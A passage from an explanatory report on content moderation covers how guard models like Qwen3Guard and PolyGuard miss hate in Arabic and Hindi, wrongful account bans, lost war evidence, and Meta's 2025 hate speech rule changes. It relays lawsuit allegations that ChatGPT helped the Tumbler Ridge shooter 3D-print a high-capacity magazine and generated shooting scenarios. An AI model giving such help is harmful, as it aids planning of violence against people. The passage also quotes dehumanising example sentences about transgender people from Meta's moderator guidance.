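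| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 64% | 4% |
| Mandarin | 23% | 24% | 61% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi (Latin letters) | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Both models flagged harmless text least often in Hindi, but they also missed hate most often in that language. If a company published only its rates of wrongful flags, it would therefore appear to treat Hindi speakers best. PolyGuard had its highest rate of wrongful flags in Arabic, along with its second-highest rate of missed hate.

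Chance alone can make a system look worse in some languages than in others, even if it treats them all equally. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if the true error rate were 10% in each of ten languages, a test with 100 sentences per language would still show an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and the worst. In their own results for these two models, chance could explain the differences between languages in wrongful flags, but not in missed hate.

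They also compared the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard with a version less than a tenth of its size. They measured the probability that each model scores a hateful sentence higher than a harmless one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. In nine languages, the average was 0.65 for the smaller model and 0.81 for the larger one. The Arabic score rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and the Hindi score was 0.54 for both, so the gap between languages was wider with the larger model.

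Native speakers correctly sorted about 86% of the Arabic sentences and 92% of the Hindi ones, averaging their accuracy on hateful and harmless text, so the sentences themselves were not the obstacle. An older type of classifier missed only 19% of the hateful Hindi sentences, though it also flagged 58% of the harmless ones.

These results are the best available comparison of recent models across languages, but they have clear limits. The sentences are artificial, and the guard models were built to check requests to chatbots. The study included none of the leading general-purpose models, which may read Arabic and Hindi much better. All three authors are affiliated with Tuteliq, a company developing systems that look for harmful behaviour rather than harmful words, the approach the paper favours, but they released their code and results so others can check the figures.

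### Too little data, or too little investment?

Arabic and Hindi have much more written text online than many other languages. Researchers call a language "low-resource" if it lacks good data for training AI, however many people speak it. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), a report by the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, compares four examples: Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia), Kiswahili (Swahili), Tamil, and Quechua, a group of Indigenous languages in the Andes. Each of the first three has at least 80 million speakers, and Quechua has about 10 million. Shahid and colleagues studied the same four. Mona Elswah worked on both studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams would be.

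Some of the difficulty is technical. Speakers mix languages in a single sentence, spell words in several ways and switch between scripts. A single Quechua word can also carry a lot of meaning: "rimanqakuma" means "they will definitely speak". Language models usually divide words into tokens according to how often sequences of letters appear in their training data, and with little Quechua to learn from, they can split such a word in the wrong places. More data would help, and so would dividing words differently. One Quechua linguist told Shahid and colleagues that results improved significantly when the team divided words according to Quechua grammar.

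Other problems come from decisions about money and staff. The big platforms already hold huge numbers of posts in these languages, and industry interviewees said they could easily use such data inside their companies. Outside researchers have much less access; TikTok, for example, opened its research interface only to researchers in the United States and Europe. The platforms often lack people to label the posts, but they could pay for that work. When the Quechua linguist's team approached Google, the company suggested that they work as volunteers.

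Hiring reflects the same priorities. Elswah and colleagues found that vendors in East Africa mostly employed Kenyans, who also moderated posts from Tanzania. A shortage of training data cannot explain this choice, since companies could hire Tanzanians to judge Tanzanian slang. Moderators in the Tamil study had to know English and reviewed posts machine-translated into English, without being told the original language. At one company, staff sometimes had Quechua posts machine-translated into Spanish for review. Another major platform had hired speakers of Indigenous languages only a few years earlier.

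Some Quechua speakers told the researchers that they posted in Quechua when they expected a platform to remove the same message in Spanish. Weaker moderation in Quechua gives more freedom both to these speakers and to people who harass them.

Elswah and colleagues also surveyed 562 frequent social media users. In the Tamil group, 58% said that a platform had removed or restricted their content, compared with 42% in the Quechua group, 41% in the Maghrebi Arabic group and 22% in the Kiswahili group. These figures cannot show in which languages platforms make the most mistakes, because some of the posts may have broken the rules and the four groups may post about different things.

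### What it means to cover a language

Meta says its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can learn "regionally specific code words, emoji meanings, and slang". If a platform previously ignored a language or relied on poor translation, even an imperfect system may be an improvement. The platform can also respond sooner to a sudden rise in abuse, because it doesn't first have to find and train moderators.

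But the 98% figure describes who could use the systems in some language, not how well they work. Meta has not published error rates for each language. Qwen3Guard's developers report that it covers 119 languages, yet the larger version missed 77% of the Hindi hate in the test above. PolyGuard's 17 training languages include Hindi and Arabic, the two languages in which it missed the largest share of hate. A company can truthfully say its model supports Hindi even if the model fails on Hindi as many people type it.

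Counting people also hides some of the languages the system does not cover. Someone who speaks Spanish and Quechua could be among the 98% because the system covers Spanish, even if it cannot read Quechua. If five billion people are online, the remaining 2% is 100 million people.

The evidence that language models are narrowing the gap is mixed. GPT-4o's results on reclaimed slurs are encouraging, and larger guard models improved greatly in most of the languages tested. But the gains were smallest in the languages where performance was already worst, and Meta employees have said that the company's systems struggle with nuance outside English. Those systems may do better than the guard models in the test, because Meta's models are probably more capable, but nobody outside the company can tell until it publishes results by language.

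### When one rule needs different decisions

Better models would reduce these inequalities, but treating posts alike can still lead to more mistakes about one group than another. Suppose two communities each write 10,000 acceptable posts. A slur appears in 900 of the first community's posts, because people there have reclaimed it, and in 100 of the second's. If the platform applies the same rule to both and removes every post containing the slur, it wrongly removes 9% of the first community's acceptable posts and 1% of the second's.

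The platform could equalise the rates by setting a higher threshold for the first community. The same sentence might then stay up or come down depending on who posted it, and more real abuse within the first community would stay up. A model that could distinguish friendly uses from attacks would avoid most of this trade-off, because it could leave acceptable posts up in both communities.

Sometimes a moderator can't tell from the words alone whether a comment is acceptable. A Swahili researcher told Shahid and colleagues that Americans casually call a friend "dawg", while in Kenya the word is disrespectful. A rule against insults might therefore allow a comment in Chicago but forbid it in Nairobi. To apply the rule's purpose consistently, the platform has to treat identical text differently, which requires it to know or guess something about the people involved. Guessing a user's ethnicity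 or sexuality to moderate their posts more fairly would create a privacy problem.

Even with equal error rates, one community can also have less reason than another to trust that a removal was correct. Suppose a system catches 80% of abuse and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable posts in each of two communities. If 100 of the first community's 1,000 posts are abusive, the system removes 80 abusive posts and 18 acceptable ones, so 18% of its removals are mistakes. If only ten of the second community's 1,000 posts are abusive, it removes eight abusive posts and about 20 acceptable ones, so 71% of its removals are mistakes. The platform could reduce that share by raising the threshold for removal in the second community, but the two communities' error rates would then differ.

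Some platforms set different rules for different places. Elswah and colleagues report that TikTok let Kenyan creators post about khat, a plant that people chew as a stimulant, but removed similar videos from Tanzania. It allowed a woman in short sleeves in a video from Tunisia, but not in one from a Gulf country. Local rules can suit local customs better, but they can also silence people who want to change those customs, including campaigners for women's rights.

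A uniform rule can fail people without producing any measurable error. Tamil users told researchers that American platforms left up caste-based harassment because their policies did not list caste as a protected characteristic. A model that ignores caste abuse is applying such a policy correctly, so a test based on that policy will not count the ignored abuse as an error.

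## What happens when the error is serious?

In an error rate, every mistake counts the same, whether the platform hid a joke for an hour or accused a teacher of exploiting children. An error is serious when it takes away a person's livelihood, sends the police to their home, destroys evidence, or leaves them exposed to someone who means to hurt them. Its seriousness also depends on whether anyone can undo the damage. A platform can restore a business's account but not the sales lost in the meantime, and it can do nothing for someone who was killed after a threat stayed online.

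Wrongful removals and missed violations can both be serious, so a platform can't avoid serious errors just by removing less or more. In many of the best-documented cases, the decision came from an older classifier, a list of known images or a human reviewer, not a language model. These cases are still relevant because platforms are now giving language models some of the same decisions.

### Accused of child sexual exploitation

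In 2025, Instagram and Facebook users in several countries said Meta had wrongly banned them for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. More than 500 people contacted the BBC about bans on this and other grounds. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes the case of Lucia (not her real name), a 21-year-old from Texas who wants to work in juvenile justice and lost her account for just over two weeks. Instagram did not tell her which post had broken the rules, but she guessed it was a picture of herself and a friend, also 21, in bikini tops. Meta restored the account about seven hours after the BBC raised the case with its press office.

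Ryan, a former teacher in London whose name the BBC also changed, spent a month appealing against his ban. The BBC understands that a human moderator then checked the account and upheld the decision. Instagram reversed the ban and apologised at the end of July, but banned him again within hours of the BBC asking about his experience. He told the BBC he feared a visit from the police.

The bans became a political issue in South Korea. Meta Korea linked them to a worldwide crackdown on child sexual abuse material, according to The Asia Business Daily's *My Post Is Pornography?*. One student lost an account after uploading an illustration for a class project, and another user told lawmakers that "now people around me are suspicious" (Moon, 2025, *Meta faces backlash in South Korea over mysterious account bans*). The country's communications regulator opened a formal investigation in February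 2026, according to Digital Today.

None of these reports shows that a language model made the decisions. *Meta admits possible AI overreach in South Korean account bans* (Lee, 2025) reported that Meta had acknowledged that its "AI-driven" tools may have enforced its rules excessively, a term that could mean classifiers, language models or both. Meta Korea also blamed a technical error. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that when the New York Times asked about five banned accounts in July 2026, Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five.

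The Times also spoke to Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years. Hackers took over her accounts, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers posted such material, the system may have classified it correctly but penalized the wrong person. Analyzing the post more accurately would not have prevented that mistake, because the clues were in the account's login history. Rodney sent Meta identity documents, complained to a US regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but she made no progress until the newspaper intervened.

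Nobody outside Meta knows how many of these bans were wrong, and some of the people who complain will have broken the rules. In July 2025 Meta said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children. If 99% of those removals were right, Meta still removed 6,350 accounts by mistake. Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews platforms' decisions for users in the European Union, examined more than 4,600 account bans on Meta's platforms, but Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 cases, MyJoyOnline reported. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) also lists child sexual abuse material among the subjects on which it cannot accept disputes, so people banned over such material cannot appeal there.

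An older case also involved the police. In August 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times on a father in San Francisco, whom she called Mark. The previous year, he had photographed his toddler's swollen groin with his phone, and a nurse had asked the family to send pictures before a video consultation. The phone automatically copied the photos to Google's servers, where an image classifier flagged them. Google closed Mark's account, which held his email, contacts and family photos, and reported him to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The police obtained the contents of the account, investigated, and concluded he had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore the account.

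Google said that its staff review such images before reporting them, so human confirmation did not protect Mark. The picture did show a naked child, but it was innocent because a nurse had requested it, which a reviewer could not tell from the picture alone. A language model might do better if it could read the family's messages to the clinic, but few people would want Google to search their medical correspondence to judge their photographs.

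### When the offence is rare

Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts, and 100 of them share child abuse material. Its detection system flags 99% of the guilty accounts and 0.1% of the innocent ones. Since 0.1% of nearly 10 million is about 10,000, the system flags roughly 100 innocent accounts for each guilty one.

Human review can improve these odds considerably. Suppose a reviewer confirms 95% of the flags on guilty accounts and 2% of those on innocent accounts, and a second reviewer then checks whatever the first one confirmed:

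| Stage | Guilty accounts | Innocent accounts | Chance that an account is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the system's flag | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| After one human review | 94 | 200 | 32% |
| After a second review | 89 | 4 | 96% |

After one careful human review, two out of three accounts still flagged are innocent. A second review clears nearly all of these innocent accounts, but by then 11 of the 100 guilty accounts have been missed.

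These figures assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the system's and of each other's. That assumption would be wrong for a photograph like Mark's, because anyone who sees the picture without the nurse's request is likely to make the same mistake. 5,000 innocent accounts would remain if the first reviewer confirmed half of the innocent flags instead of 2%. Reviewers may also defer to the system, and a language model used for the second check may make the same mistakes as the system.

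If one account in 1,000 were guilty, the same system would flag about one innocent account for each guilty one. Matching known images by their fingerprints should also produce far fewer false positives than judging new photographs, if the list of fingerprints is correct.

### One mistake, many removals

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the national police crest, showing three officers beating a person on the ground. Sixteen months later, after only three views, Facebook removed it because it matched an image in a "Media Matching Service bank". Meta uses these banks to store digital fingerprints of images and videos it has already judged, so that its software can act on every copy. A reviewer had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank for content related to criminal organisations.

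The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, against incitement to violence. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), 215 people appealed against removals of the cartoon and 210 of them won. The successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but the company had still not taken the image out of the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case with Meta. Meta then reversed the remaining removals and the penalties that came with them. It gave the Board the total number of removals but barred it from publishing the figure. If one person in ten appealed, the total would be about 2,150.

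Meta told the Board that two reviewers normally have to agree before an image enters this kind of bank. That check went wrong somehow, and the software then repeated the error without anyone looking at the cartoon again.

Copying a decision concentrates errors, though it does not necessarily increase their average number. Suppose any single judgment about the cartoon has a 2% chance of being wrong, and users post 1,000 copies. If a different reviewer judges each copy, about 20 will come down. If one judgment decides them all, there is a 98% chance that none comes down and a 2% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is 20 either way, but in the second case the cartoon may disappear from Facebook altogether, which matters a great deal when it criticises the police during a protest.

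A mistake in a shared prompt or model can spread more widely than one in an image bank, which affects only copies of a single image. If a language model treats any mocking depiction of police brutality as "glorifying violence", it may remove this cartoon, other cartoons and satirical poems, including ones not yet made. The mistake is also harder to trace, because there is no single entry to find and delete, and staff have to notice what the removed posts have in common. If appeals go to the same model with the same prompt, they will probably fail for the same reason the posts were removed.

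Concentrated errors are at least easier to spot. A 98% success rate on appeal is hard to miss if someone is responsible for monitoring it. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses action on a cluster of matching content after a small number of successful appeals so that people can review it again. More of Meta's teams were expected to adopt the feature. Meta declined to publish error rates for the banks, arguing that the rates would give an incomplete picture of its enforcement. A platform could build the same kind of breaker for a language model by grouping similar removals that cite the same rule.

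Banks can also protect victims, in which case the serious error is leaving an image out. *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (Oversight Board, 2024) compares two sexual deepfakes, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian one. Meta had put the first in a bank because the media had reported on it. It added the second only after the Board asked. Most victims of such images are not famous, so a system that relies on press coverage would leave them to find and report every copy themselves.

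### Evidence from wars and protests

A video of an atrocity can be evidence of a crime, but it can look much like the graphic content platforms try to remove. Telling the two apart is harder during a war, when people post more violent material and platforms are under pressure to act quickly.

After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the thresholds at which its classifiers removed content from Israel and Gaza under four policies, including those on hate speech and graphic violence. A classifier then removed a video showing the effects of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Meta's systems rejected the user's appeal, also based on a classifier score, and no person reviewed either decision. The Oversight Board concluded that the lower thresholds had led to the "drastic removal of non-violating content related to the conflict".

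Meta had acted as if the war made missed violations (M in the threshold formula, W / (W + M)) more harmful. That was reasonable, but the war also made wrongful removals (W) more harmful, because footage from a bombed hospital matters more than most videos do in peacetime. A lower threshold makes sense only if M has risen by a larger proportion than W.

Text can serve as evidence too. Kenya's interior minister, Kipchumba Murkomen, called for police to shoot protesters who approached police stations. Two Facebook users posted what he had said, one with a video and the other with a quotation, and Meta removed both posts for incitement. Meta's *Kenya's Cabinet Secretary Remark* (2025) acknowledges that this was a mistake, which the company corrected after the Oversight Board raised the case. The mistake resembles confusing quoting a slur with using one, but here the people who most needed to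 see the quotation were those the minister had threatened.

There are few counts of lost evidence. In 2020 Human Rights Watch checked the social media posts and videos cited in its reports and found that 619 of 5,396, or 11%, were no longer online. The count doesn't separate out those removed by automated systems, and it includes only material that researchers had found before it disappeared. When a platform blocks a video during upload, no investigator sees it, and the only copy may be on the phone of someone in a war zone.

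Restoring a post repairs only some of this damage. A court can still use a video restored after a month, but that is too late for a protester deciding whether to walk past a police station. The Oversight Board also warns that automated systems act so quickly that violations, including mistaken ones, can accumulate and lead to an account being disabled before its owner has had much chance to object, which is a particular danger for journalists and activists who regularly post violent footage.

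### Threats that stayed up

During anti-immigrant riots in Britain in the summer of 2024, a Facebook user called for people to smash more mosques and set fire to buildings where "scum" were living, according to Meta's *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024). Other users reported this post and two more that supported the riots. Meta's automated tools left all three up and rejected those users' appeals. The Oversight Board's *New Cases Involve Posts Shared in Support of the UK Riots* explains that no person at Meta assessed any of the posts.

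Meta admitted that it should have removed the first post, but only after the Oversight Board had selected the case. In *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025), the Board overturned all three of Meta's decisions and found that each post had created a risk of "likely and imminent harm". This finding does not establish that anyone attacked a building because of the posts. The ruling came in April 2025, more than eight months after the riots.

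An Ethiopian family alleges that violations missed by Facebook contributed to a killing. Meareg Amare was a professor at Bahir Dar University, in a region bordering Tigray, where government forces were fighting a rebel group. In October 2021 his son Abrham reported two Facebook posts that gave Meareg's location and falsely accused him of helping the rebels. A month later, men in special forces uniforms shot Meareg outside his home. Facebook had not removed either post by then, according to allAfrica's *Courts Push Back On Meta's Legal Strategy*, an account from the claimants' side.

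Abrham Meareg is now suing Meta in Kenya, along with Fisseha Tekle, another Ethiopian, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation. They also allege that Facebook's recommendation systems spread violent posts during the war, as The Star's *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025) reported. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power to hear the case. The High Court disagreed in April 2025, and Meta's lawyers asked for permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International's *Meta can be sued in Kenya for role in Ethiopia conflict* (2025). The ruling concerned jurisdiction, so the court has not decided whether the posts led to the killing.

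The two cases call for different remedies. In Britain, automated systems misjudged the reported posts, so a better model or a human reviewer might have helped. In Ethiopia, Facebook allegedly did not act on a specific warning for a month. Neither a model nor a moderator could have established from the words alone that the accusation against Meareg Amare was false. But a post that gives a man's location and calls him an enemy during a civil war is dangerous whether or not the accusation is true, and a policy could require moderators to treat it that way.

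Whether a platform corrects a serious error can depend on whether the victim knows people who work there. In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, which the Oversight Board decided in June 2026, an Instagram account had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta acted only after she complained to employees she knew.

### When to tell the police

Platforms report some users to the authorities. Meta disclosed that Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation, about 28,000 a day, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the last quarter of 2025. Over two million were about shared photos or videos of abuse, and more than 660,000 were about inappropriate interactions with children, including cases in which a child seemed to be in imminent danger. Any of these reports could lead to the rescue of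 a child, but a mistaken one could put an innocent parent under investigation.

Chatbot companies face a harder version of this decision when a user describes violence that has not yet happened. The leading case is a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed several people, including students and members of the attacker's family. The attacker had used ChatGPT beforehand. An amended lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the chatbot helped with 3D-printing a high-capacity magazine and generated elaborate mass-shooting scenarios, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026).

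OpenAI had noticed the account before the attack. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reported that British Columbia sued the company in California in September 2026, alleging that it flagged the conversations and failed to warn the police. A complaint described in EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) also alleges that OpenAI twice rejected a recommendation to refer the account to Canadian police. OpenAI says its reviewers did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules required for a referral.

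If both accounts are accurate, detection worked, and a more accurate model would not have changed the outcome. People saw the conversations and decided that they fell short of a written standard, and the dispute is about that standard. The word "imminent" makes it strict, since someone can seriously plan an attack for months before choosing a date. Without that word, the standard would cover more people who intend violence, along with many more who are writing a thriller, venting about a colleague or describing thoughts that frighten them.

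To judge OpenAI's rule fairly, we would need to know how many other users had similar conversations and hurt nobody. The lawsuits cannot show this, and OpenAI is in the best position to estimate it. If there were ten such users, most people would probably want the company to have called the police about all of them. If there were 50,000, the police could not have investigated each one properly, and some of the visits would have gone badly for innocent people.

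Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, describes a conflict between reporting threats and protecting users' confidentiality. Confidentiality has practical value too, because people who expect a chatbot company to report them may stop confiding in the chatbot, including those whom the conversation might have calmed down or directed to help. But while anyone who saw the public call to burn buildings in Britain could have told the police, the company may be the only one able to give a warning when someone describes a plan only to a chatbot. This is a good reason for it to accept more false alarms than a social network would.

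What OpenAI has changed since the shooting is also in dispute. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised publicly, but the British Columbia lawsuit alleges that the company never delivered the safety reforms it promised.

### Confirmation, delay and temporary penalties

The threshold formula suggests how a platform could combine its safeguards. In the rare-offence example, if permanently banning an innocent person is as bad as leaving a guilty account alone, the threshold for a ban is a 50% chance of guilt. If a two-day restriction does a twentieth as much harm to an innocent person and stops a guilty one while it lasts, its threshold is about 5%. The system's flag is right 1% of the time, so on its own it justifies neither penalty. The chance of guilt rises to 32% after one human review, which is enough for the restriction, and to 96% after a second, which is enough for the ban.

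Many people would say that leaving a child abuser's account open is much worse than a mistaken ban. If it is ten times as bad, the thresholds fall to about 0.09 for the ban and 0.005 for the restriction. The platform should then restrict all of the flagged accounts immediately, including 10,000 innocent ones. Taken literally, the formula would also justify permanent bans after a single review, when 200 of the 294 remaining accounts are innocent. The platform doesn't need to ban them at that point, because a second reviewer can reduce the 200 to four while the restriction is in force. The main advantage of a temporary penalty is that it gives the platform time to be more certain before imposing a permanent one.

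Meta told the Oversight Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking the rules. It can warn an account, stop recommending it, or stop it from broadcasting live. The next major step is to disable the account permanently.

Cost is a weaker objection to human review for the gravest accusations than for ordinary posts. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each of the 28,000 child exploitation reports that Meta sends in a day, the work would take about 930 hours, which fewer than 120 people could do in eight-hour shifts. The harder problem is giving reviewers enough information. A reviewer who spent two minutes on the same photograph would not have cleared Mark, and a human check did not clear Ryan. Reviewers need to see the surrounding posts, any signs of hacking and the user's explanation. The user can explain a post only if the platform identifies it.

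Sending doubtful cases to people can also help when a classifier is known to miss context. Instagram's nudity classifier once removed a Brazilian post about the symptoms of breast cancer, although the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image. Meta improved the system's ability to recognise such context. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send to human reviewers 2,500 pieces of content that Meta would previously have removed.

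Even temporary penalties can do harm, however. In March 2026, Meta flagged the accounts of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband and had nearly a million followers, for deletion over alleged fraud. Meta took a week to reject her appeal, according to Constantin, and even a week's closure is expensive for a business that finds its customers on Instagram. Duncan Edmonstone, who has advanced lung cancer, told the BBC that he lost access to his patient support groups for 12 days. A platform that hides video evidence of war crimes can keep a copy for investigators, but the public still can't see the news.

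Delay does the most harm when violence is close. The British riots lasted nine days, so a ten-day review would have come too late. In such a case, the platform could hide a specific call to attack people as soon as its system flags it with fairly high confidence, have a person check the decision within hours, and leave the account open until then. Someone whose post was hidden by mistake would lose a few hours of attention. A private conversation with a chatbot has no post to hide, and the company cannot take back a call to the police, so a person has to review the conversation quickly before the company calls.

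## Who writes and revises the platforms' rules?

OpenAI based its decision not to call the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting on a standard that someone at the company had written, "credible and imminent planning". At social networks, which are also private companies, some employees write the rules for posts and others approve them. The company can change those rules when it likes, within legal limits.

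For *The New Governors* (2018), the American law professor Kate Klonick interviewed people who had built the moderation systems at companies including Facebook and YouTube. She compares platforms to governments because they have detailed rules, trained staff to apply them and ways of revising them, although users have no vote. She found that the companies' early lawyers brought in American ideas about free speech, and that the companies moderated mainly because their business depended on meeting users' expectations. In *Custodians of the Internet* (2018), the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie argues that moderation is central to what a platform offers. He also points out that companies write their public guidelines for advertisers and lawmakers as well as for users. Guidelines written to reassure all three may not help a moderator judge a difficult post.

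### From one page to 26,000 words

In Klonick's account, Facebook's moderators still worked from about a page of instructions in 2009. It listed a few things to delete, such as Hitler and naked people, and moderators otherwise removed whatever made them feel bad. Dave Willner, who later co-wrote the advice on language models described above, drafted a replacement of about 15,000 words. Gut feeling had been good enough for a small team in California, but thousands of reviewers in several countries could not use it to reach the same answers.

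Majumdar and colleagues counted the words in four current policies:

| Platform | Definitions of what is banned | Reasons and principles | Detailed rules | Total | Share that is detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 242 | 1,574 | 1,198 | 3,014 | 40% |
| X | 423 | 2,668 | 6,321 | 9,412 | 67% |
| TikTok | 2,810 | 1,993 | 5,840 | 10,643 | 55% |
| Meta | 1,854 | 3,156 | 21,288 | 26,298 | 81% |

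Meta's stated reasons are about twice as long as Bluesky's, but its detailed rules are nearly 18 times as long. The true length of Bluesky's detailed rules is uncertain because Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow. The researchers used the rules of Hive, Bluesky's image-classifier supplier, as Bluesky's detailed rules for the labels that Hive automates.

Meta has described its rule-making process more fully than most companies have. A change may begin with a news story, a complaint from an advocacy group, or a reviewer who cannot apply the existing rule. Policy staff collect examples, consult academics and outside organisations, and draft several options. Lawyers assess the legal risk, operations staff say whether reviewers could apply each option, and the communications and government-relations teams give their views. The options then go to a regular meeting called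 the Policy Forum. The company began publishing minutes of these meetings in 2018.

The government-relations team has an awkward role because it must also stay on good terms with politicians whose posts may break the rules. In 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook's top policy executive in India had opposed applying the hate speech rules to a politician from the ruling party, and had told staff that punishing such politicians would hurt the company's business there. Facebook replied that political affiliation had not been the only consideration.

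Platforms also write more guidance for the people who apply their public policies. The Guardian published leaked parts of Facebook's guidance in 2017, and Facebook published much of its internal rulebook the following year. It kept some of the guidance private, including examples of posts that moderators should leave up.

Moderators also help improve the rules. Palla and colleagues describe how the people who label posts test a draft policy by inventing scenarios and reporting where it is ambiguous. A Meta employee made a similar point about the company's cuts, telling the Guardian, as Harrison Dupré reports, that human reviewers are "kind of essential" for both nuanced decisions and policy decisions. A language model can flag a case as uncertain, but it does not report, unprompted, that a rule makes no sense.

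### What Meta changed in January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta rewrote its hate speech rules and announced that it would enforce many of its rules less aggressively. Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, compared the old and new texts using Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to companies' terms. The new text explicitly allowed users to call people mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation. It also allowed users to argue for keeping women out of military, police and teaching jobs, and to argue the same about gay people on religious grounds.

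According to Schneider, Meta also removed bans on describing women as household objects, calling transgender people "it", comparing groups to filth or disease, denying that a group exists and blaming a group for spreading Covid-19. From its explanation of the policy, Meta cut a sentence saying that hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and may promote violence offline. Fortune (2025) reported that slurs, blackface and Holocaust denial remained banned.

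The announcement changed enforcement in four ways:

- **Fact-checking.** Meta ended its programme of independent fact-checkers in the United States and replaced it with Community Notes, which users write.
- **Searching for violations.** Automated systems would look mainly for serious ones, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. For less serious ones, Meta would usually wait for a user to report the post.
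- **Confidence.** The systems would need to be much more certain before removing anything.
- **Second opinions.** A language model would check some posts before Meta acted on them.

Raising the threshold for removing a post means that fewer innocent posts come down and more violations stay up, even though the written policy stays the same. Meta has not published its thresholds, so users cannot tell how much the balance between the two shifted.

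If a language model giving a second opinion can only stop removals, it will tend to reduce wrongful removals but leave more violations up. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 posts, 800 of them correctly, and the language model confirms 95% of the correct flags and 30% of the mistaken ones. Meta would remove 760 violations and 60 innocent posts. Precision would rise from 80% to about 93%, but 40 violations that the classifier had caught would stay up.

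### The reasons, and the reaction

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented the changes as a return to the company's "roots around free expression". In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (2025), he said that governments and traditional media had "pushed to censor more and more", that restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender had fallen out of step with mainstream debate, and that automated systems were making too many mistakes. Meta's own estimate of its mistakes in December 2024 supports the last claim, which is the easiest to check.

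Some free-speech organisations had wanted such changes for years. FIRE, an American free-expression group, said they closely matched its 2024 recommendations. Inserra (2025), of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the changes praiseworthy in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*. The digital rights group EFF (2025) also supported reducing automated mistakes, noting that they had censored LGBTQ+ content. But it hoped Meta would loosen its restrictions uniformly, not only on "hot-button U.S. political topics".

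Critics thought Meta was trying to please Donald Trump, who was about to return to the presidency and whose supporters had long complained of censorship. Some employees were reportedly furious (Pringle, 2025, *Meta staffers reportedly furious after Mark Zuckerberg’s hate speech update*). The motive matters to whether the rule will last, because a company that rewrites its rules to suit one government may well rewrite them for the next. It does not settle whether people should be able to argue on Facebook about who may serve in the army, since a company can adopt a sensible rule for a bad reason.

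Meta usually takes months over a major rule change and consults people outside the company, but the New York Times reported that Zuckerberg had prepared this one in about six weeks with a small group, surprising even some of his own policy staff. In April 2025 the Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". Meta had not said publicly whether it had first examined the effects on human rights.

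The Board asked Meta to assess those effects, particularly on LGBTQIA+ people, immigrants and users in poorer countries, and to report on its progress every six months. It also asked whether less automated detection would do more damage in countries at war or in crisis. About 95% of Meta's users live outside the United States, though the arguments behind the revision were largely American. But on the same day, a majority of the Board upheld Meta's decision to leave up two videos that misgendered transgender people, because the videos concerned a matter of public debate.

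### What the moderators' version said

In the public text, Meta still promised to remove dehumanising speech, so a user could not easily tell whether the rules permitted calling a transgender person "it". Two days after the announcement, Meta's moderators received guidance that permitted this. Platformer's *Inside Meta’s dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people* published some of the examples that the guidance listed as acceptable, including "Trans people are freaks", "Women are crazy" and "A trans person isn't a he or she, it's an it."

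A language model given only the public policy could reasonably remove the last of these as dehumanising, while a moderator with the internal guidance would leave it up, though both would be applying Meta's rules. For posts like this one, the outcome depends on the examples in the internal guidance, which Meta did not intend users to see.

### Did the revision make Facebook worse?

Meta had reported halving its enforcement mistakes in the United States, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) later reported a reduction of more than 75%. Some of both reductions would follow from removing less content. Meta also said that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not rise during 2025.

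The second figure is flawed because prevalence depends on what the rule bans, and Meta had just narrowed the rule. If insults that Meta no longer banned doubled after January while those it still banned stayed level, the measured prevalence of hateful conduct would not rise. To compare the two periods fairly, Meta would have to label posts from both under the same policy, old or new.

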